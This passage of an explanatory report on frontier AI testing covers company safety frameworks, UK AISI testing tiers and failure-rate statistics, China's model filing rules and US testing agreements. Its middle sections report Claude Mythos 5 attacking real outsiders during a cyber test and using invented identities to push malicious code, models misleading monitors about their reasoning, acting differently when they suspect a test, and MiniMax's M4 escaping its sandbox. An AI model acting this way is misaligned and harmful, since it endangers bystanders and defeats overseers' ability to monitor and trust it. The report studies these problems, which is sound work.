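| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |

The scores are low partly because the criteria describe what mature industries do. A fairer comparison is with what AI companies already do. A framework that combined the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median of 18%, so most companies could improve a great deal by copying their rivals. All twelve companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept, and without a stated limit, outsiders can't tell whether a test result should have stopped a model.

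The study scores companies' promises, which they don't always keep. xAI had committed to sharing its results but released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual published account of a model's tests. xAI's draft framework had set specific capability thresholds, and Grok 4 exceeded those for cyberattacks. The final framework, published a month after the model, left the thresholds out. Small differences in score mean little, because the scoring involves judgment and SaferAI had helped write G42's framework, which came third. Anthropic's one-point lead is for version 2.2 of its framework, the last version to contain the promise to pause.

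### Doubts inside the companies

On 24 November 2026, Mills reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates, who described models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests and that sometimes hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a misleading version of it. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first.

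OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility began in training. The spokesperson added that Anthropic might slow down or hold back, even at a cost.

Anonymous sources can't show how many employees share these doubts, and worried employees are more likely to talk to a reporter. Still, neither reply disputed the central claim, and Anthropic's pause on releases followed within a week. The article also describes a debate about keeping future frontier models for internal use only. This would satisfy any rule about release, but the most powerful models would then be used internally, where the frameworks are weakest.

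### Can a company in a race bind itself?

Anthropic's February decision is the best evidence for the view that a developer can't keep a promise to pause if its rivals carry on. Suppose two developers, Larkfield and a rival, are each three months from a dangerous model, and each would pause if it were sure the other would. If Larkfield promises to pause regardless, it loses the race whenever the rival carries on. If it promises to pause only when the rival does, it avoids that risk, but neither will pause until one goes first or someone they both trust can vouch for them. Anthropic's current promises are mostly conditional, and it concedes that it will often lack the information to know whether the conditions are met.

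Anthropic's six-week delay shows that a leading developer can slow down alone. Six weeks is a significant delay when rivals are a few months apart, and Anthropic accepted it within days of going public. But the ability to pause does not oblige a company to do so, and a company that can pause for six weeks may not be able to pause for a year.

Amodei wants binding laws on testing, but also argues that good practices spread by example. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asked new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join, and that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice. Amodei is an interested party, and the mechanism he describes works for practices that attract staff and customers, which a long pause may not do.

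The better defence of voluntary frameworks is that they gave legislators something to copy. GovAI credits them as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. METR had described such policies in 2023 as practice for regulation. Legislators probably could not have written those rules as quickly without working examples from the companies.

Legislators, however, mostly copied the duty to have a framework and left much of its content to the developer. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is still legally unclear what counts as a violation. The threat of a fine could lead a company to keep a promise that it would otherwise weaken under competitive pressure. It also gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer "may consider" to "will". Anthropic removed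 its clearest promise within two months of the California law taking effect.

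## The UK AI Security Institute and what a test result can show

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the government's science and technology department, tests frontier models. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, founded it as the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, and it took its current name on 14 February 2025. No law requires developers to give it their models, and it cannot delay a release or fine anyone.

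AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, an account of the institute's first year, describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world. The institute receives £80 million a year, according to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026). In December 2026, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, contrasted that figure with worldwide spending on AI of more than £2 trillion a year, which is at least 25,000 times as much.

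### Access by agreement

A developer that cooperates gets expert criticism of its safeguards and an independent check on its safety claims. The institute often gets deeper access than a customer would. As a trusted partner it can, for example, switch off the filters that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. This is an advantage of voluntary testing, because a company forced to allow testing might give less access.

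In September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the institute. The model is designed for cybersecurity and the life sciences, and Anthropic offers it only to approved users. Jones (2026) reports in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that only American vetting organisations had received the model and that Anthropic had never bypassed the institute before. OpenAI's Astra did go through British tests that week.

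On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The White House had reportedly asked both companies to keep their new models from the institute until American authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico). It had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October (The Straits Times, 2026, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, citing the Telegraph). The institute published results for Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5 later that month, when both were already in use. Its access had depended on decisions by the US government and the companies, in which it had no formal say.

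### From access to report

The institute concentrates on models that seem likely to match or beat the best existing ones, using training compute as a rough guide. It tests whether a model can help with chemical or biological weapons or cyberattacks, how well the model acts without supervision, how it might affect people, for instance by manipulating their beliefs, and whether its safeguards hold. To fit this into the weeks before a release, the institute has piloted three tiers of testing. A worrying or surprising result in one tier leads to testing in the next.

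| Tier | What testers do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Run automated questions and tasks in many areas | A few days, or one to two weeks with checks and a report |
| Standard | Adapt prompts and tools to the model; devise new attacks on its safeguards; have experts examine some results | One to two weeks |
| Elevated | Have experts probe the model at length; sometimes run trials with volunteers | Several weeks |

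The trials with volunteers, called human uplift studies, compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. They come closest to measuring how much a model would help a criminal, but they take too long to run for every danger. The automated tests are quick, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. An unremarkable result in the light tier ends the testing, and AISI doesn't know how often that tier misses something a higher tier would catch.

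The first two tiers can take four weeks together, which would use up the whole of the European code's minimum period for most evaluations.

After testing, the developer gets feedback and the government gets information about what the model can do. The institute does not certify models as safe, because it considers the science not mature enough for that. The developer decides whether to change anything, even if the institute thinks the model is dangerous.

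The institute now tests models before and after release, but it describes testing at intervals across a model's life as more sophisticated. Under that approach, it would first test Larkfield's model Heron when a checkpoint outperformed the best existing models during training. It would test Heron again if Larkfield later gave it new tools or let customers train it further, or if outsiders published a better way of running it as an agent, since that could increase its abilities without Larkfield doing anything. The institute can watch for these later changes itself, but it will learn about a mid-training checkpoint only if the developer tells it.

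### Should Britain make testing compulsory?

Business Secretary Jonathan Reynolds rejected compulsory independent testing in a BBC interview on 6 December 2026. The argument, according to Business Quarter, is that companies in the United States and China build nearly all frontier models, so a British law can do little to slow them. It could, however, lead them to withhold their models from Britain, which would then lack the technology it needs to defend itself against other people's AI. Reynolds also said that Britain relies on sector-based oversight (EconoTimes, *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight*, 2026).

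Metreweli had argued the opposite the day before. She wants it to be a normal requirement that developers give independent researchers access before commercial release, like the requirements makers of aircraft and medicines already face. She would extend this to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee had made a fuller case in November. Its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), lists ten gaps in British rules, including no legal right of access to models, no duty to report incidents, no power to stop a release, and weak controls on training and internal use. The committee argues that the government, answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks society accepts.

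Reynolds is right that Britain has less leverage than the FDA, which controls access to a market drug companies need. A British testing law would not have produced the missing tests in September either, because Anthropic and OpenAI would have had to defy the White House or delay their British release. But the episode also weakens his case for staying out of the developers' way, since Britain had no such law and its testers still lost early access. The United States had also banned exports of an earlier Mythos model for part of the summer.

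The argument about access also applies mainly to rules that can hold up a model's release. A duty to report incidents need not delay any product, and protection for whistleblowers places little burden on a foreign developer. Sector-based oversight fills few of the gaps the committee identified, since a regulator of banks or hospitals sees a model only once a bank or hospital is using it.

The government hopes to gain leverage over developers by acting with other countries. Britain will chair the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and plans to propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants this to cover technical standards, transparency and independent verification, and has kept open the option of introducing protections at home before the talks finish. The institute depends on developers' goodwill until these countries agree on a shared rule, which developers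 would find much harder to avoid than a British one.

### What testers can miss

Even with legal access to models, the institute would still be uncertain how much a test result proves. It tries to elicit a model's full abilities by rewriting prompts, training the model further on similar tasks, giving it tools and getting round its safeguards. It concedes that it is still far from being able to claim that its tests show the most a determined user could achieve. A low score therefore shows the minimum a model can do and leaves the maximum uncertain.

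Elicitation can also make a model look more capable than it is. If testers tune their prompts on the same tasks they later use for scoring, the score partly reflects the tuning, so the institute keeps separate sets of tasks for tuning and scoring. Similarly, if testers spend two weeks getting the best out of a new model and two days on an old one, some of the difference between the models' scores will come from the extra effort.

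Tests also become less useful as models improve. A test is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that testers can no longer use it to distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. *UK Government Confirms AI That Completes Corporate Network Attacks Autonomously*, a post by Basckeira, reports that in April 2025 no model could complete any of the institute's expert-level hacking challenges. It also reports that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, could carry out an attack on a simulated corporate network by itself. A saturated test can still show that a model has crossed a threshold, but testers need a harder test to measure how far past that threshold the model is. Harder tests take longer to write and run, while the time before release stays the same.

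### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose Heron completes 300 runs of a conduct test without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of 300 clean runs would be 0.99^300, or about 5%, and at any higher failure rate the chance would be lower. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is no more than about 1%. Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives a quick estimate of this bound.

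A bound of 1% sounds reassuring until the model is in wide use. Over a million uses, it allows up to 10,000 failures.

| Independent runs with no failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, meaning that each has the same chance of failure whatever happened in the others. Suppose the 300 runs were 30 tasks repeated ten times each, and Heron always behaved the same way on a given task. The testers would then have only 30 separate observations, and the bound would rise to 9.5%.

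The figure for a million uses also holds only if the tests resemble real use. Attackers search for requests that work and share them, so a safeguard that fails in 1% of random tests could fail far more often in practice. If a model behaves better when it recognizes a test, even a huge number of clean runs may be weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere.

These limits make it important to fix the acceptable failure rate before testing begins. The institute aims to define in advance which results would put a model over each capability threshold. Pistillo and Stix (2025), in *Assurance of Frontier AI Built for National Security*, similarly advise American defence and intelligence agencies to write down the expected results before testing and compare them with the actual results afterwards. They add that existing tests cannot guarantee that a model will behave as intended and can only uncover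 reasons to distrust it, so they compare testing to a background check.

Larkfield's limit for July, that no run may escape the inner sandbox, doesn't specify the number of runs. Even if all 40 runs had stayed inside, the true escape rate could still have been as high as 7%. A better rule would require Larkfield to show, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below 1%. That takes 299 runs without an escape, or 473 if the rule permits one. Larkfield must choose between these before testing. Otherwise, if a run escaped in the first 299, it could keep testing until the total looked good enough.

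Even a 1% chance of the worst outcomes is far too high, and nobody can watch three million long runs by an agent in the weeks before a release. Developers therefore have to rely on containment and monitoring as well as on the model's good behaviour. In July 2026 the institute discovered that its own containment and monitoring had fallen behind.

### The July 2026 test

The exercise compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks on which models attempt hacking challenges. Seven models made 122 runs, and in each run the model tried to find a protected piece of data. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute deliberately left internet access on, so that the models could download tools, and switched off the developers' cyber filters. Both were common practice in tests of a model's maximum ability.

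In ten of the runs, a model acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise. The institute counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused.

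The behaviour began on 25 July. Security staff noticed unusual network traffic on 28 July and stopped every run within an hour. The institute found no resulting harm, but acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it had depended on people being alert.

Some of the causes lay in the test. A faulty prompt in some runs led the model to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules, and it had no instruction to leave outsiders alone. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with weaker models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. But Mythos 5 also went beyond the task in some runs where its instructions were enough to finish properly, so the faulty prompts can't be the whole explanation.

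The runs were not fully independent either. One agent left accounts and instructions online for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them. Nine bad runs out of 43 are therefore weaker evidence of a 21% failure rate than they would be if the runs had been independent.

The institute has since added finer controls on network access, along with monitoring that can block an action during a test. Staff must now justify internet access each time.

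### What the replays found

The institute then investigated why the model had acted as it did. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. In long tasks, a model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers added facts to that summary, for example that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection. Separately, they asked it directly whether continuing would be harmful.

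Once the researchers had added about four facts, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet even with 16 added facts, it still attacked in every run they sampled. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 3% is high for something the model was explicitly told not to do.

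Six of the seven models in this experiment often attacked even after answering the question correctly. The result depends somewhat on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, what three of the models said clearly differed from what they did. With either wording, testers cannot learn how an agent will behave by asking it questions.

Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was simulated. It took a file of instructions for AI coding tools as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such files too. Its invalid arguments always supported carrying on, which the researchers call a form of motivated reasoning. This is a problem for monitoring because someone reading the model's reasoning may accept its excuse. Anthropic concluded that, for this reason, one of its monitors would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct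 in a separate incident at the company.

Anthropic published its own analysis the same day, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), which calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". But before release, Anthropic had judged Mythos 5's behaviour roughly comparable to that of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8. The institute's next experiment suggests that Anthropic's pre-release tests missed a large difference between the two models.

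### Did newer models improve?

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which offered a chance to attack an outsider. They measured how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to that outsider and, when it didn't, the main reason stated in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
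|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

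The reasons a model doesn't attack matter as much as how often it attacks. GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both scored 0%, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because something blocked it, so a more capable model with the same tendencies might not stop. OpenAI's next two models attacked more often. The 8% for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because that model often ran out of room for its working text before the challenge ended.

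Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 look far better, but the improvement is hard to interpret because they also suspected a test much more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that its conduct was being tested in only 2% of runs. When models had this suspicion, it generally led them not to attack. The newer models may have learned to respect other people's systems, or they may have become better at spotting this sort of test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. The institute's published evidence doesn't rule out either one.

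Suspicion can also make a model look more dangerous than it is. In 89% of its runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated. A model that thinks its target is imaginary may attack more readily than it would in real life, so 32% could be an overestimate. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise testers to treat bad conduct as important evidence even when a model thinks it is in a simulation. That advice is sensible because in July Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them anyway.

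Reading a model's reasoning will not always reveal that it recognizes a test. Before releasing Mythos 5, Anthropic found that the model did not always state its suspicions. The other approach is to build tests that are harder to recognize. For one set of tests, AISI simulated the work of a coding agent inside an AI company, which substantially reduced how often models considered the possibility of a test. It also took tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent and ran them in the simulation. If a model suspects a test even when given one of these real tasks, something in the simulated surroundings must be causing the suspicion.

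Better-disguised tests help, but they still leave doubt about whether a model behaved differently because it recognized the test. In AISI's tests, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 made no spontaneous attempt to sabotage safety research. AISI called the result encouraging but said it could not rule out an effect of evaluation awareness.

### Who is writing the standards?

Testers share tools but have agreed on few rules for testing. The institute publishes Inspect, free software for writing and running tests, and guidelines on sandboxes. It built its simulated hacking challenges on Petri, a free tool from Anthropic. Common software makes tests easier to repeat, but testers must still decide how many runs are enough, how much elicitation to attempt and what failure rate to accept. In 2023 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the American standards agency, noted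 that experts had not agreed on robust ways to measure whether an AI system is trustworthy.

In its guidebook on testing AI systems during development, the US defence department expects a system to be reliable, meaning that it does what its designers intended and avoids undesirable behaviour. A companion principle requires that people can switch the system off. Pistillo and Stix argue that agencies still lack directions for testing either property in practice. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the federal government assigned the defence department, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, NIST and the US testing centre to revise the defence rules and draft a standard on AI assurance for the intelligence agencies.

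Pistillo and Stix want the new guidance to require tests for eight kinds of covert misconduct, including sabotage, lying and deliberate underperformance. An agency would test a model in a controlled setting first, then in low-stakes work, and only later in more sensitive roles. If the model behaved worryingly at any stage, it would go back for closer inspection.

These standards would apply only to models that the agencies buy, so a developer could still sell a failed model to anyone else. But a large customer can attach consequences to a test. Pistillo and Stix suggest that agencies write the expected results into contracts for prototypes, and award the production contract only if the model achieves them.

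## China's compulsory checks before public release

Before offering a chatbot to the Chinese public, a company must test the model, submit its paperwork and let officials try the model. The legal basis is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which seven central government bodies issued in July 2023. The measures cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. Article 17 requires a security assessment and a filing from any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", which in practice means almost any public chatbot or image generator.

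### How a filing works

The internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), runs the system with its provincial offices. Bit Wise, a pseudonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk, reconstructed the procedure in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* from official documents and interviews with Chinese lawyers in spring 2024. A company first registers its algorithm, which is largely a formality. For a public-facing product, it then makes a second, much harder filing, which includes a safety self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

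The company also creates test accounts for the provincial office so officials can question the model before launch. Some lawyers said the CAC gives this testing to outside agencies. No official document describes what the tests contain, though everyone Bit Wise spoke to expected politically sensitive content to be the top priority.

If officials don't like the answers, the company retrains the model and the officials test it again. One lawyer said it isn't really possible to fail, because a company can always adjust its model and try again, but some may repeat this process for a long time. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many models are stuck in the process.

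Scholars disagree about whether this amounts to a licence. Angela Huyue Zhang describes a system in which many firms only register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something closer to licensing by withholding acceptance until a model satisfied them. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan. The change happened without new wording in the law. Article 17 refers to a 2022 rule that let companies file recommendation algorithms up to ten working days *after* launch, yet officials now test chatbots before launch.

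The system has grown quickly, from 190 filed models in August 2024 to 346 services by the end of March 2025, according to Xinhua's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025). The Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), a notice on recent filings, puts the total at 1,245 services by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had been registered with a local office, a lighter process open to products that call an already filed model.

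The measures, though called interim, are now in their fourth year. They have probably lasted because companies need access to the Chinese public and the state has a permanent interest in controlling what that public reads, neither of which depends on continued worry about advanced AI.

### The pass marks

Detailed numbers first appeared in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document from TC260, the national committee on cybersecurity standards. Its successor, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, is a full national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Companies are not legally required to follow it, but they use it to prepare their filings.

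Both documents list the same five groups of risks, 31 in all:

- eight kinds of content that violate "socialist core values", such as inciting subversion, separatism or ethnic hatred;
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as infringing intellectual property;
- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- two kinds of inaccurate or useless answer in sensitive services such as medicine.

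The developer writes its own questions and updates them at least monthly. It then draws random samples and checks the answers.

| Check | 2024 document | 2025 standard |
|---|---|---|
| Safe answers | Bank of at least 2,000 questions; samples of 1,000 checked by hand, by keyword and by classifier; at least 90% clean in each | Same bank and pass mark; one sample checked by hand and one by technical means |
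| Questions the model should refuse | Bank of at least 500; sample of 300; at least 95% refused | Same |
| Questions the model should answer | Bank of at least 500; sample of 300; at most 5% refused | Same |
| Training data | 4,000 items checked by hand, at least 96% clean; a tenth of all data checked by technical means, at least 98% clean | Same, for each medium (text, images, audio, video) |
| Weapons, malware, deception, self-replication | One sentence, no tests | No mention |

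The limit on refusals stops a developer from passing the checks with a model that refuses to discuss anything sensitive. Some of the questions a model should answer are about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", so it has to discuss these subjects in an acceptable way.

Under the 2024 document, a developer could run the assessment itself or hire an outside agency. If it ran the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report. Bit Wise reports in *China’s GenAI Content Security Standard* that almost no developers had hired an agency. A company that missed a requirement could still submit its report with an explanation and a plan to fix the problem, so the pass marks were partly a basis for negotiation.

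### Testing Heron in China

Suppose Larkfield were a Chinese company and wanted to offer Heron as a public chatbot. In the test of safe answers, staff find 934 of 1,000 clean and the software classifies 921 as clean, so Heron passes both checks. It refuses 291 of the 300 questions it should refuse (97%), which also passes. But it refuses 24 of the 300 it should answer (8%), above the limit of 15. Under the standard, a model's output complies only if every result is good enough, so Heron fails.

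Larkfield trains Heron to refuse less often. Heron now wrongly refuses only 12 questions, but it correctly refuses 279, six short of the 285 it needs. After another round of training, it wrongly refuses 14 and correctly refuses 287, so it passes.

The provincial office may still send the submission back. NetEase, a technology company that helps others comply, told clients that these offices often want more than the standard requires. It recommended a refusal rate of at least 97%, or 291 out of 300, and a bank of 5,000 to 10,000 questions instead of 2,000.

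A model with serious failings can still pass. The 90% mark applies to all 31 risks together, and a developer needs only 50 questions on each of the political and discrimination risks. A sample of 1,000 from a bank of 2,000 would include about 25 questions on each. Heron could therefore give an unacceptable answer to every question about terrorism, ethnic hatred and violence and still score about 92.5%, if it answered the rest acceptably. A model can also pass by luck. If Heron mishandles 30 of the 500 questions it should refuse, its true refusal rate is 94%, but a random draw of 300 will still pass about one time in six. The standard doesn't limit how many times a developer may redraw the sample.

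Another reason the required tests are easy is that they consist of plain questions and answers. Developers don't have to attack their own models, for instance by giving an academic pretext for a forbidden question. They do have to watch for such attacks once the service is running, and the officials' own tests may be tougher.

Little of this testing is made public. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) cites a count by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies had released since 2021. Only nine of those models had results available by launch. The companies may have tested many more in private, and must have done so for filed services, but outside researchers can't check those tests.

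### Hacking, weapons and loss of control

A sentence in the 2024 document directed developers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to the use of AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons. The document set no tests for these dangers, and the 2025 standard dropped the sentence. Some dangerous answers would still count against a model, since the 31 risks include promoting terrorism and endangering people's health. But a content test examines a model's written answers to questions, so it can't measure how much the model would help a skilled attacker or what it does when it runs as an agent.

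A 90% pass mark makes sense for rude or biased answers, which users see one at a time, but it would be far too low for instructions on spreading a pathogen.

Newer Chinese rules mostly extend the system to more products. They cover labels on AI-generated content (March 2025), services that imitate human companions (April 2026) and agents (May 2026). *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a set of safety tests that the authorities began building in July in response to concerns such as data leaks and false answers. Liability law adds some pressure after release. *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026) reports that, under a Supreme People's Court opinion, the provider of a software model is liable only if it was at fault, but is expected to take more care when the model is more autonomous.

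Work on the most extreme risks mainly happens outside the filing system. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and Concordia AI published the second version of a risk management framework for frontier models in July 2026, but it isn't law. Ma (2026), in *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, reports that around the start of December DeepSeek published a policy on systemic risks that sets stricter conditions for releasing its most advanced models.

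Ma also describes M4, a new model from MiniMax. During evaluations and reinforcement learning, M4 broke published cryptographic schemes, found serious, previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and combined flaws to escape its sandbox and attack MiniMax's own infrastructure. MiniMax strengthened its defences and left some abilities out of the public version, reserving them for a small group of Chinese research institutions. Testing for the 31 risks would not have required MiniMax to look for these abilities.

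Compliance Week's *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built* (2026) makes the optimistic claim in its title that when a Chinese company builds a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's Mythos, the state will already have a way to hold it back. Officials do already have the legal power to keep a model from the public, which the British institute lacks, and they could add hacking tests without creating a new institution. But they would still need testers who can measure hacking ability, and finding them takes longer than writing a new rule.

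### Before the public sees a model

M4's attacks also happened at a stage the filing system doesn't cover. The Interim Measures apply to services offered to the public, so a company can use a model internally without filing it.

The standard does set some duties for developers during training. They should reject any data source in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", treat safe output as one of the main measures of progress, retest after changes and look for hidden backdoors. But officials see the evidence only when the company files, and developers don't need anyone's permission at any checkpoint. After release, developers must repeat their assessment following an "important" update, but the standard doesn't define "important".

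Open-weight models are another weak point in the rules, which are written for services that people reach through an interface. It is less clear what the rules require of a developer that publishes its weights for others to run. Shen (2026), in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*, reports that analysts thought tighter rules might come soon as these models caught up with the frontier. Tighter rules would have a downside for China, because its AI industry has grown largely through open release.

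### Has Washington copied the pattern?

In May 2026 the American government announced agreements to test several companies' models before release. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, argues that this arrangement closely resembles China's system. In both countries the state wants to see powerful models early, because action after release may come too late.

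Carvao also gives the main reply, that the two countries' reviews differ in purpose and legal setting. China's review is part of a system of information control, while the American one concentrates on cybersecurity and national security and operates under a constitution that limits government control of speech. The American agreements were also voluntary, whereas China's review is compulsory.

I think the reply is right about what the two governments test for, but it doesn't remove the worry that such a system could become licensing. Carvao warns that this can happen gradually to a safety review without limits in statute, and wants Congress to define which models and risks the review covers and how long it may take. China's history supports the warning, since officials there turned a registration requirement into a permit requirement by being slow to approve registrations. An American agency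 that companies were afraid to offend could do something similar.

### How 24 countries compare

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a November report for the World Internet Conference in Beijing, compares how ready 24 countries are to govern frontier AI. It uses 130 yes-or-no questions, answered from public evidence up to 31 August 2026 and grouped into 22 indicators. On each indicator, a country gets a tier of S (the highest), A, B, C or D. The tier depends on which conditions the country meets, so many minor measures can't make up for a missing essential one. The report counts S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". It gives no overall scores or rankings.

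Three of the indicators bear on testing before release.

| Indicator | What tier S requires | Countries in S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing and evaluation | Published attack tests on named models; published tests of whole systems or agents; an arrangement for assessment before release | Fewer than 40% |
| Control of deployment | Approval or filing; required safeguards; published access controls; a way to suspend or withdraw a system, and actual use of such measures since 2024 | About a fifth |
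| Independent verification | Compulsory assessment by an outside body or authority before use; certification or accreditation; supervision after launch; published findings | More than 40% |

The low figure for control of deployment suggests that few governments could stop a dangerous model quickly, or have ever tried. The first indicator's tiers can't show which countries require testing before release. A country can reach tier A through published attack tests and system tests alone, without such a requirement, while one that requires testing but publishes nothing may get only a C.

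They also record whether an arrangement exists, with little information about its quality. A bank of questions about socialist values and a month of expert work on pathogens would both count as assessments before release. Qiao and colleagues set a higher standard in their own recommendations, at least where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse. In those cases, they want testers to check the model for dangerous capabilities and deliberately attack it before release, with thresholds set in advance. China's published standard for filings doesn't require any of these steps.

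## The US testing centre and the 2026 executive order

The American counterpart of the British institute is a small centre within NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. It has no legal power to delay a release. The centre has had three names in three years. The department founded it as the US AI Safety Institute after President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

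The centre outlasted the order, probably because its access to models came from testing agreements it had signed with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. Both companies kept those agreements. In June 2025 the department renamed the centre the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that the centre renegotiated the two agreements to suit the new administration's priorities. By October 2026 the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI.

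### What the agreements give

On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers to five. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes the terms in general language. The centre can test models before and after release, and developers frequently hand over versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

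By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of state-of-the-art models that were still unreleased. Those unreleased models may all have been finished, because a developer can hold back a finished model for months. NIST's announcement doesn't mention checkpoints from the middle of training.

Meta was not among the five developers. The Congressional Research Service adds that the earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI did not provide for public transparency about the tests. The centre gets only $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

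### The June order

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Within weeks the White House was considering a formal government review of all new models. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026), citing the New York Times, reported that some officials wanted the government to see each model first but not to have the power to block it. Trump was due to sign an order on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, describes the order he signed on 2 June as a scaled-back version.

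This is Executive Order 14409, which appears in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its review of models works in three steps:

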